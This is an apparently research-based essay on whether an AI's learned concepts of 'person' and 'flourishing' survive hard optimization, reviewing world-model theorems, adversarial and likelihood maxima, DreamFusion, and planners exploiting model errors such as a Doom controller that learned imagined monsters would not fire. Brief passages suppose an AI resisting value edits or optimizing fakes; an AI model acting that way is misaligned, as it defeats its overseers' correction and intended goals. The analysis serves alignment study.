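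Byrnes would let training build the world model first and attach the value afterwards. In his model of the brain, one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, roughly a weighted average of the values of its components. If someone you idolize tells you that the moon is wonderful, "moon" gets a high value, and so do thoughts that contain it, such as flying there.

An AI that has learned from human language will have a concept of human flourishing, because it has to work out what people mean by the phrase. Engineers would find the network activity that represents this concept, set its value very high and set the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then judge its plans by how strongly they activate the concept.

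Byrnes doesn't know what such an AI would do. He thinks it at least plausible that the result would be good, or even great. That is far more hopeful than Soares, whom he understands to be at least 90% confident that an AI's goal won't come anywhere close to the intended one. But he has a long list of doubts:

- If engineers look for the concept by watching which parts of the network respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find "person saying the words" instead. Byrnes would check the candidate with interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings. He adds that the AI might need some training in a robot body to learn that the real world is real and videos aren't.
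- The AI might stop people from changing themselves, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for the original concept.
- Useful habits would acquire value of their own, and the AI might come to prefer them to flourishing.
- The AI has to understand flourishing before it is able and willing to resist the edit.
- The concept is a loose bundle of associations. As the AI learns more and the world changes, they may come apart, and nobody would control which of them it kept.

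His account of motivation suggests another problem. The moon lover also comes to value trading cards with the moon on them, because the thought of such a card contains the thought of the moon. By the same rule, the AI would place some value on a film about flourishing people. It might value the film much less than the real thing, but films would take fewer resources to make, so an AI that adds up value over many instances could end up making a lot of them.

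### The raccoon that looks like a skunk

A world model can also represent what causes what. In work published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil studied how children do this by telling them stories about altered animals. In one story, which JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* recounts, a raccoon ends up black with a white stripe, and with implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Keil asked whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. According to the summary by Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, kindergartners tended to think such animals had changed, but fourth-graders said they had stayed the same. Children of all ages judged manufactured things by the result, so they considered a tire made into a shoe to be a shoe.

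Asplin ran a version with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and added some animals they were unlikely to know. In one story, surgeons made a hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, look like a goose. The seven-year-olds mostly said the animals had become a different kind of animal, while the ten-year-olds and adults often said they hadn't, and that their babies would look like the original animal. Everyone who expected this of the familiar animals expected it of the unfamiliar ones too. They can't have been recalling facts about hoatzins, so they must have been applying a general rule about animals.

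The rule amounts to a small causal model. An animal's species affects both its appearance and its offspring, and surgery affects only its appearance. Writing *do( )* for something that an outsider brings about, the older children tell apart two quantities:

*p(skunk | looks like a skunk)* ≈ 1

*p(skunk | do(make this raccoon look like a skunk))* = 0

A pure image classifier estimates only the first. It would answer "skunk" if shown a convincing photograph of the altered animal, and so would a ten-year-old who hadn't heard the story. But the child, unlike the classifier, can use the story. More photographs wouldn't help the classifier, because a photograph doesn't show what the animal's parents were. A language model can read the story, but answering "raccoon" would be weak evidence that it has a causal concept, because it has probably also read about Keil's experiment.

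People's own concepts are less tidy than this. Some of Asplin's participants said the animal had changed but its babies would look like the original. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* contrasts the theory that people believe in fixed essences with evidence that their concepts are flexible. It finds that chemists and laypeople think of water differently. The concept of a person also has borderline cases.

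Still, a causal concept gives an AI grounds to reject many substitutes that look right. The AI could reject the smiling mannequins, for example, because they have none of the biology that normally produces a smile.

### What a capable agent has to know

It's an open question whether trained systems have concepts like this. The term "world model" is itself vague. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. Two theorems from Google DeepMind use precise definitions and show what a sufficiently competent agent must have learned.

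Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe the world as a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each variable has finitely many values, and the network includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the variables that its utility depends on. Classifying something fits this condition, but steering a robot usually doesn't.
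- The best decision depends on how the world works, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent decides well after every "local intervention", meaning a change to a variable that doesn't depend on any of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred.

If the agent's decisions are always optimal, they determine the whole causal network behind the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities, for almost all such tasks. The proof mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. Enough of these proportions determine all the probabilities. If the agent gets slightly less than the maximum utility, the recovered network has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack weak causal links.

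The theorem covers classifiers, so they don't have to lack causal structure. A classifier that stayed accurate through every known change, including surgery on raccoons, would have to contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt's examples of such changes include adversarial robustness, which ordinary image classifiers badly lack. Richens and Everitt expected a similar result for tasks in which the agent's actions do change the world, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

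Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees them fully, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal can require up to *n* steps in order, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine". For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

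*|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]*

To get the estimate, the proof gives the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals which of two probabilities is larger, and a series of choices narrows down *P*. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

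They also tried the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Under this formula, a very competent agent can still have a world model that is badly wrong about rare events. With *n* = 201 and δ = 10%, the model's estimate for a transition with a true probability of 50% is off by at most about 5 percentage points. For a transition with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate could be anything from zero to about 4 in 1,000. The theorem covers strange states of the world only if the agent is competent at goals that involve them, and an AI's training would hardly include arrangements of matter that nobody has ever built.

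The theorem leaves two further gaps in the argument about "person". It shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. They also point out that an agent can be competent at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent could therefore pass their test without knowing that being a skunk causes the stripe, which the older children understood. The requirement that the agent see everything may matter less, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

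### Good predictions from the wrong model

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions. Newton's law of gravity generated all the data, so they then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet.

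It predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas didn't include the distance between the two bodies. A much simpler method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

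They also tested networks trained on the board game Othello, whose top predicted move was almost always legal. When these networks then learned new tasks from a few examples, they tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When reconstructing the board, a network often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned enough of the board to do what its training rewarded, which can still be a lot. On a new task, judging which player had more pieces, a transformer with the Othello training was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one without it. Richens and Everitt cite earlier work in which researchers changed a network's internal representation of the board and its predicted moves changed to match.

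Three language models from 2025 also did badly in a small test. Each model got a planet's positions and the size of the force at 2% of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The instructions didn't mention force. The models could surely have quoted Newton's law, but they mostly failed to apply it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the network began training with no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbors. Even after training, its internal map of space was too distorted to give the reliable distances that the law of gravity requires. Liu and colleagues instead used plain numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Networks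 given many past positions then fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, while those given only the last few developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory.

Both kinds of network can predict an orbit, but only the Newtonian one represents why the planet moves that way. As in the counting argument about labels, both models fit the data, and the network's design determines which one it learns. A highly capable AI would have to succeed at far more tasks than a network that only predicts orbits, so it would come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, though no real system will meet them fully.

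### "Is a tree" and "would be called a tree"

A rich and accurate world model would contain more than one concept that fits what the AI's trainers meant. The essay *Some thoughts on human abstractions* considers an AI that learns to predict how people sort things into trees and non-trees. People use some mental procedure that a good enough fake can fool. To predict their answers, the AI needs a model of that procedure, including its mistakes. Whether people would call something a tree is therefore a different variable from whether it really is one.

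If people label 10,000 objects and 20 of them are fake trees that fool the labelers, an AI that answers according to "is a tree" disagrees with 20 labels, while one that answers according to "a human would call it a tree" disagrees with none. If training attaches value to whichever concept best matches the labels, it favors the second. The difference is tiny, so the network's built-in tendencies could still lead training to favor the first, but more labels of the same quality wouldn't help it do so.

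A world model does not prevent this mistake, because both variables describe the real state of the world. The AI could know which trees were papier-mâché and still value them, because it values people's verdict. The same mechanism is behind Yudkowsky's horde of fake programmers and Byrnes's worry about finding "person saying the words".

One commenter on the essay objected that AIs will also learn by acting under human supervision. An AI that gets approval for cutting down a tree would have to learn how the word "tree" relates to actual trees. The essay's author answered that the human giving approval still uses the same procedure to identify trees, so a papier-mâché replacement can fool them. Trainers can partly address this by inspecting some of the fakes closely and correcting their labels, but this separates the two concepts only for fakes that people can expose.

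The author's main hope is that "is a tree" will be useful to the AI for its own purposes, or easy to derive from concepts that are. The author concedes, though, that the concept may not be well defined. It could be defined as the verdict people would reach after studying biology for as long as they liked, but they might never reach a stable verdict. The author also agreed with another commenter that the ordinary human procedure might be good enough for an AI that doesn't optimize very hard.

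### Concepts with no human counterpart

That hope depends on how much the AI's way of dividing up the world resembles ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, gives three reasons to expect differences. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people may use theirs because of human needs and human brains. Other concepts may be more useful than ours for hard problems. And the world may be very different from our picture of it, so a better model would have to differ from ours too.

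According to the essay, these reasons probably matter most for theoretical concepts. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, but the Greeks' idea of a dog still works. For everyday categories such as trees, tables and people, the features people use may predict what belongs as well as any others. The essay argues that once an AI can reliably identify these things, its concepts of them are unlikely to become more alien as it improves.

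This is a reasonable argument about "person", at least for the people an AI is likely to meet. It is much weaker for "flourishing", which nobody can point to the way they can point to a dog. The argument also doesn't show that the AI would plan with the human concept. The Othello networks grouped boards by their legal moves because their task required it, and a capable AI might likewise use "person" to predict what humans say but plan with categories that humans have never named. The essay also raises the more drastic possibility that an AI might revise its picture of the world so thoroughly that it no longer counts human beings among the things that exist. Its author doesn't know how much of a problem that would be in practice.

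## Whether consistency and prediction keep a concept's maximum realistic

Even if an AI's concept of a person resembles ours and plays the same role in its world model, a search for whatever scores highest on that concept could end at something strange. There are two main reasons to hope it wouldn't. The concept is linked to many others, such as "has a heartbeat" and "remembers yesterday", so a fake would have to satisfy those too. The concept is also part of a model that predicts what the world contains, and a good predictor gives a low probability to things that never occur. Most of the evidence on both points comes from images, where researchers can run the search and look at the result.

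### Faking the wings and hiding the fur

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues for consistency in *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*. He starts with a toy model that records whether there is a cat, how many legs it has and whether it is grinning. In reality, if there is no cat, there are no cat legs and no grin. But a neural network that estimates all three values could output a grin without a cat, because nothing forces its estimates to satisfy this rule.

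Armstrong then considered a photograph of a pig, altered by an attacker so that a classifier labels it an airliner. If the network also had outputs for "has wings" and "has fur", they could still show fur and no wings, which doesn't fit an airliner. The attacker could try to fake the wings and hide the fur too, but Armstrong hoped that every extra feature would make this harder. He expected smarter algorithms to get better at avoiding such mistakes when the categories are clear, like pigs and airliners. He was less hopeful about "human happiness", which he called underdefined.

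A commenter doubted that the outputs would clash at all. The network might call the pig an airliner because the alterations make it detect wings and no fur. Armstrong answered that the attacker must then make the network misread more features, each in the right way, which is harder than pushing in a single direction. The commenter replied that each added feature makes the attack easier. If shifting a feature by *d* takes effort *d*² and the attacker needs a total shift of 10, then moving one feature by 10 takes effort 100, while moving a hundred features by 0.1 each takes 100 × 0.01 = 1. In general, spreading a total shift *S* evenly over *n* features takes effort *S*²/*n*.

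The commenter's arithmetic holds if the network adds up its features, because small changes to many features can then add up to as much as a large change to one. Armstrong's argument holds if each feature has to pass a separate test. If each of *n* features must shift by at least 1 and the attacker has to shift each one separately, the total effort is *n*, so a hundred features take a hundred times as much effort as one.

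Attackers seldom pay for each feature separately, though, because one change to the pixels can shift many features at once. Suppose that each feature responds to changes in one particular direction in pixel space, and that the cosine of the angle between any two of these directions is ρ. The least effort that shifts all *n* features by 1 is then

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

With a hundred features, this comes to 100 if the directions have nothing in common (ρ = 0), about 9 if ρ = 0.1, and about 2 if ρ = 0.5. Adding more features cannot raise it above 1/ρ. The protection consistency gives therefore depends less on the number of features than on whether they rely on different evidence. A network that learned "wings", "fur" and "airliner" from the same photographs probably computes all three from many of the same edges and textures. Even separate networks have a lot in common, since the images that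 Nguyen and colleagues evolved could fool three of them at once.

The features of a person are more varied than those of a pig in a photograph. They include what the person will say in a conversation, what a blood test would find and what will happen if the person gets no food. A fake that passed all those tests might be harder to build than a real person, in which case nothing would push the search toward the fake. But a feature helps only if the AI's preference depends on it. An AI could correctly predict that a mannequin has no heartbeat and still give it a high score, just as it could identify which trees were papier-mâché and still score them highly.

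Armstrong's essay also includes examples that are awkward for his own argument. The Egyptian god Anubis has a jackal's head on a human body, and dragons combine features that no real animal has together, yet people easily imagine both. So a concept that excluded every unfamiliar combination of features would be stricter than ours, and might exclude someone with a mechanical heart from being a person. A concept loose enough to include that patient has to include some combinations that never came up in training, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

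### Three ways to get a cat from a model

The argument from prediction needs some probability theory, because a model that knows about cats can produce a picture of one in several different ways. A classifier estimates *p(c|x)*, the probability of the label *c* given the image *x*. A generative model, which learns the distribution of its data and can produce new samples from it, may instead estimate *p(x|c)*, the probability of the image given the label. Bayes' rule connects the two:

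*p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / p(x)*

Since *p(c)* is the same for every image, the image with the highest *p(c|x)* is the one with the highest ratio *p(x|c)/p(x)*. This ratio measures how much more common an image is among pictures of cats than among pictures in general. An image doesn't have to be common to have a high ratio. One that almost never occurs can have a higher ratio than every photograph, provided it is even rarer among pictures of other things.

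Here is an example with invented numbers, in which half of all pictures show cats:

| Image | How many there are | *p(x given cat)*, each | *p(x given not cat)*, each | *p(cat given x)* | Share of random cat pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat photograph | a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | nearly all |
| Gray smudge | one | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 50% | one in a million |
| Strange texture | one | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 99.99999999% | one in 10³⁰ |

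Maximizing *p(c|x)* gives the texture, while maximizing *p(x|c)* gives the smudge, which is a thousand times more likely than any single photograph of a cat. Sampling from *p(x|c)* means drawing each image as often as it occurs among pictures of cats, and this almost always gives an ordinary photograph.

Even if all the probabilities in the table were exactly right, a search for the highest *p(c|x)* would still return the texture. Real models also make errors, and probably make their worst ones on images unlike anything in their training data, the kind this search tends to find.

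### The face at zero

In the 2022 comments on Grace's essay, people disagreed about which of these procedures mattered. One commenter thought Soares's remark about the most face-like image was confused. The networks that make convincing portraits are generators, which turn a list of random hidden inputs into a picture. The commenter wrote that, to a machine-learning researcher, the most face-like image would be the one generated where the hidden inputs have the highest probability density, which is where they are all zero. The commenter tried this with StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator, and got an ordinary human face.

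Others replied that this was the wrong image to look at. An AI that wants something to be as face-like as possible would look for the highest score, however improbable the image. Similarly, someone who wants to write a really good essay looks for the highest-quality essay rather than the likeliest one, which would be a single word or, with a correction for length, the same word repeated to fill the space.

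Generators like StyleGAN train against a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell their pictures from real photographs. Several people in the discussion said Soares must have meant the image that such a classifier scores highest. They expected that image to look weird or horrifying, though one admitted to not having tried it. Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes portraits by maximizing a classifier's score, because it doesn't work.

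The critics of the zero experiment were right that Soares's argument concerns what an AI would choose when maximizing a score, and a generator's likeliest output is weak evidence of that. The experiment also failed to show the likeliest face, which isn't the one at zero. The generator stretches some regions of its hidden inputs and squeezes others, so the images need not be densest where the inputs are densest.

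The design of the original StyleGAN better explains the ordinary face. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) used 512 hidden inputs, which a small network maps to a second space of 512 numbers that control pose, hair and other features. They noted that the center of this second space gives "a sort of an average face", and they avoided its extreme regions when choosing pictures to show readers. An input of zeros probably lands near that center, though not necessarily exactly on it.

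The commenter also thought that the trick would work on diffusion models, which make pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Linear combinations of Gaussian latents in generative models* (Bodin, Ek and Moss, 2024) shows that it fails on two popular ones, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. The most probable starting point has a vastly higher likelihood than any real sample, but neither model can turn it into a plausible picture. Bodin and colleagues also tried starting from a list with the same number in every position, scaled so that its length as a vector was the most typical for random noise. This failed too, because the networks had come to rely on other properties of random noise that the list lacked.

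### Why the likeliest thing is untypical

The most probable starting point is one that a model never encounters, as a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times more probable than any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But nobody will ever see it, because there is only one such sequence and an enormous number with roughly 600 heads. The most probable essay repeats one word for much the same reason. It uses the most predictable continuation at each step, while real essays contain many mildly surprising words.

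The same thing happens with the hidden inputs of a generator. If each of 512 inputs follows a standard Gaussian (the usual bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1), the density at distance *r* from the origin is proportional to *e*^(−*r*²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the square of each input averages 1, so a random sample's squared distance from the origin is about 512, and its distance is about √512 ≈ 22.6. Nearly all samples lie within about 2 of that distance, even though the density there is about *e*^256, or roughly 10¹¹¹, times lower than at the origin, because there is so much more space there than near the origin.

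The peak of a density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose incomes in a town follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $40,000 and a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. The density is highest at about $24,500 if income is measured in dollars, but at $40,000 if it is measured in logarithms of dollars. Similarly, "the likeliest possible person" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way of describing people. Sampling doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same results under any description. Neither does the classifier's maximum, because the choice of units cancels out of the ratio *p(x|c)/p(x)*.

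### What the likeliest images look like

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on, although researchers had hoped that low likelihood would identify unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that can compute the exact likelihood of any image, on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a likelier image.

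The difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Under Glow, a typical house number was therefore about 2^3300 times likelier than a typical picture of the kind the model had trained on. Images of a single flat color were the likeliest of all, at 0.589 bits per value. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Two other kinds of generative model behaved similarly, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed the results.

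Nalisnick and colleagues traced this to simple pixel statistics. The house numbers have about the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, much as the origin sits in the middle of the Gaussian. Making a picture grayer also raised its likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures. Samples from a CIFAR-10 model don't look like house numbers, so a model can learn what its data is like and still give its highest likelihoods to something else. They noted that other researchers had made the models better at detecting unfamiliar images by using different measures or by including unfamiliar images in the training.

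Someone happened to test images of house numbers and flat colors, but a deliberate search for the most likely images could find different ones. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) ran such a search on diffusion models in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. Ordinary sampling removes noise in steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one. They followed this process down to a chosen noise level and then finished without adding more, which steers the result toward higher likelihood. The method finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data. On CIFAR-10, though, its images were likelier than all 512 ordinary samples they were compared with, at every noise level tried.

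When Karczewski and colleagues switched methods early, at high noise levels, they got blank images. Switching in the middle gave pictures that looked like cartoons, although the models' training data, which included photographs of faces and churches, contained no cartoons. Switching late gave blurry pictures. They also blurred real photographs of faces and found that this always raised their likelihood, and that more blur raised it more. Across 1,344 blurred and unblurred pictures, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how far a standard file format could compress the picture, so the likeliest images tend to be the simplest.

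These results suggest that maximizing a generative model's *p(x|c)* produces images with too little detail, whereas maximizing a classifier's *p(c|x)* often produces images full of meaningless detail. People can at least recognize a cartoon of a face, so prediction does keep the result closer to what they would accept. But an AI that tried to create the likeliest possible people might create simple, nearly identical ones, or nothing recognizable if the maximum is the equivalent of a blank image.

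### Classifiers that model the whole image

A generative model can also serve as a classifier. Given an image *x*, it computes *p(x|c)* for every label *c* and uses Bayes' rule to get *p(c|x)*. Nguyen and colleagues expected this kind of model to be harder to fool.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on the related problem of shortcuts, cues that work in training but fail elsewhere, like the weather in Yudkowsky's tank story. For images, they trained a diffusion model to remove noise from a picture given its label. To classify a new picture, they added noise to it many times, had the model estimate the noise given each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error.

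In Waterbirds, one of the tests, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so an ordinary classifier tends to learn the background. It got 32.2% right on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 79.4% for the generative classifier. On tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the ordinary classifier got 78.3% right and the generative classifier got 90.8%. The generative classifier also did best on the hard cases in the other three tests, but in the one on detecting toxic comments, its accuracy on ordinary examples was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the usual method.

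Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the classifiers train. Once an ordinary classifier gets most examples right from the background, its errors are so small that it has little left to learn from. A generative classifier still has to model the bird. In the comments task, the training signal faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one, which supports this explanation. Adding a generative task to an ordinary classifier didn't help.

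They also compared a simple generative method with an ordinary one on artificial data with one genuine clue, one shortcut and many irrelevant features. When the genuine clue was very reliable, the generative method barely used the shortcut after 16 examples, while the ordinary method kept using it until it had thousands. When the genuine clue was much noisier, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both common and rare cases. So its advantage depends on the data. "Person" may have enough reliable clues to benefit, but it's harder to be confident about "flourishing".

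All of these tests use real pictures and comments. A classifier can ignore the background in every photograph and still have a strange maximum. Applying Bayes' rule to a generative model gives the same ratio that produced the texture in the table, so even a perfect generative classifier would score that texture higher than a photograph of a cat.

A simple way to avoid this is to add a small constant, say 10⁻¹⁵, to both *p(x given cat)* and *p(x given not cat)* before taking the ratio. An ordinary photograph still scores 99.9%, because the constant is tiny compared with its probabilities. The texture drops to 50%, because the constant is much larger than both of its probabilities. In effect, the classifier no longer favors either label for images that fit neither.

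In 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues used this device in a classifier for handwritten digits, with a separate generative model for each digit. They then ran gradient ascent from random noise, aiming for 90% confidence. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave high confidence to unrecognizable images, but the generative classifier did not. This is good evidence that changing how a system computes its score can remove the kind of image Soares had in mind. However, digits are much simpler than photographs, and the constant only helps when the model gives strange images a low likelihood under every label.

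### Steering a generator toward a score

Many image generators combine a predictor with a score. Roughly speaking, they draw each image *x* with a chance proportional to

*p(x) × p(c|x)^λ*

With λ = 1, by Bayes' rule, this is the same as sampling from *p(x|c)*. A larger λ gives the label more weight, and in the limit only the images with the highest *p(c|x)* remain. So λ sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly the search favors high-scoring options over typical ones.

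In the cat example, the protection is very strong. The texture scores 99.99999999% and an ordinary photograph scores 99.9%, but photographs come up 10³⁰ times as often. For the two to come up equally often, 0.999^λ would have to be about 10⁻³⁰, so λ would be about 69,000. A system that uses both kinds of information can therefore push fairly hard for "cat" and still produce cats. The protection is weaker if the score has no upper limit, because the texture can then outscore the photograph by a much larger margin.

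Grace's defenders in the 2022 discussion had this kind of system in mind. One of them argued that an AI could choose plans the same way, by drawing from those that are realistic according to its world model and favoring the ones with good results. A grotesque face would then correspond to an unrealistic plan, which would merely fail. The danger would come from a score too crude to separate good outcomes from bad ones, as if someone wanted a picture of a happy human and got a realistic picture of a corpse.

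A critic agreed that staying close to ordinary images prevents nightmarish results, but pointed out that it does so by giving up some of the score. The loss is small for faces, because faces are common, but much larger if the goal is something that has never existed. The critic thought that most good futures would look strange to us now. The critic also made a testable prediction that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get from a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces and then steered by a face classifier.

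The critic's objection is serious for an AI with ambitious goals. It matters less for what such an AI would count as a person, because ordinary people are common in its data and its model would assign them a high probability. The predictor would then favor real people over molecular mannequins. It is less clear whether it would still do so after the AI had filled part of the world with mannequins, because a model that keeps learning would come to assign them a high probability too.

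### Animals with several faces

DreamFusion, a system that Google researchers introduced in 2022, comes closer to a maximizing search. It makes 3D objects from a text description, using a diffusion model that has learned only from flat pictures:

1. Start with a random 3D scene.
2. Produce a picture of it from a random camera angle.
3. Add noise to the picture and let the diffusion model, which also gets the text, estimate the noise.
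4. Adjust the scene so that its picture moves toward what the model would have produced, and go back to step 2.

An ordinary image generator draws one sample and stops, but DreamFusion keeps adjusting the same scene toward images that are more probable under the diffusion model. It uses a λ of around 100, where ordinary image generation often uses less than 10. The resulting objects are still recognizable, such as a squirrel when the request is for a squirrel. If a diffusion model's concepts were like an ordinary classifier's, the result should be a lump with a meaningless texture.

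They have characteristic faults, though. The colors are too strong, the surfaces are too smooth, and different runs give similar results. Some animals also have several faces, one on each side of the head. This is a failure of consistency, because nothing in the search checks that all the views belong to one animal with one head. The diffusion model evaluates each view separately, and most photographs of animals show the face, so a face improves the score of almost every view.

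DreamFusion reduces the problem by adding words such as "front view" or "back view" to the text, depending on the camera angle. MVDream (2023) uses a diffusion model trained to produce several views of the same object together, which makes extra faces much rarer. ProlificDreamer (2023) replaces the search for a single best scene with something closer to sampling from the range of plausible scenes. It works with an ordinary value of λ and gives more natural colors and finer detail.

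The first fix supports Armstrong, because checking the views together caught an error that checking them one by one had missed. The second supports the people who distinguished sampling from maximizing. An AI's world model would represent a person as one body with one history, so it should already contain the kind of check that DreamFusion lacked. But DreamFusion's builders knew what to fix because they could see the extra faces. A fault in an AI's concept of flourishing might be much harder to notice, even for someone examining the result.

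## What planners do to their own world models

DreamFusion searched a model of pictures, using a procedure that engineers had set up. A planner runs a similar search on its own forecasts of what its actions will cause. A planner is closer than an image classifier to the AI in Soares's argument, because its model has to predict the world and it does the optimizing itself.

### How a planner selects for errors

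Model-based planning repeats four steps:

1. Propose some sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Score each predicted result, for example by its distance from a goal.
4. Keep the best sequences, then either carry one out or use them to propose better ones.

In most of the recent studies, the goal is a picture, such as one of a cube in a certain place. A network turns pictures into lists of numbers, and the world model predicts the next list from the current list and the action. A plan's predicted score is the squared distance between the last predicted list and the goal's list, and lower scores are better.

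Planners differ in how they propose actions. A gradient planner adjusts the actions in small steps, much as the search on a classifier adjusts pixels. The cross-entropy method might draw 300 random action sequences, keep the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and draw the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30.

Model exploitation means choosing actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Suppose that a plan's true cost is *C* and that the model underestimates it by ε, so the predicted cost is *C* − ε. A plan can then score well because *C* is low or because ε is high. If *C* and ε are uncorrelated among the candidates, the share of a difference in predicted cost that is real is, on average,

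*var(C) / (var(C) + var(ε))*

Early in a search, the candidate plans differ a lot, since some head for the goal and others run into walls. If the standard deviation is 10 for *C* and 3 for ε, about 92% of the variance in the plans' scores reflects real differences between them. Later, all the remaining plans are fairly good. If the standard deviation of *C* has dropped to 2 while that of ε is still 3, only about 31% of the variance is real, and the planner is selecting mostly for errors.

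This makes further search wasteful but not yet harmful, because 31% of an improvement is still an improvement. Search does harm when the plans the model misjudges most are also bad, which can easily happen when those plans lead to situations unlike anything in the training data.

### Monsters that never fired

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

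In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance goes into each predicted frame:

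| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller wasn't really exploiting anything. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made exploits less reliable, but too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from.

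The controller's goal was sound throughout, since surviving was also the aim of the real game. The error was in the forecasts about fireballs.

This problem was familiar by 2022. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that plans optimized against learned models often "look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories". They noted that researchers planning with such models tended to use simple search methods to avoid this.

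### Longer searches, worse plans

The problem persists in recent world models, though not with every planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on a simple maze. The gradient planner steadily lowered its predicted distance from the goal but didn't get closer in the simulator. The cross-entropy method showed practically no gap between predicted and simulated distance, suggesting it was fairly safe from the problem.

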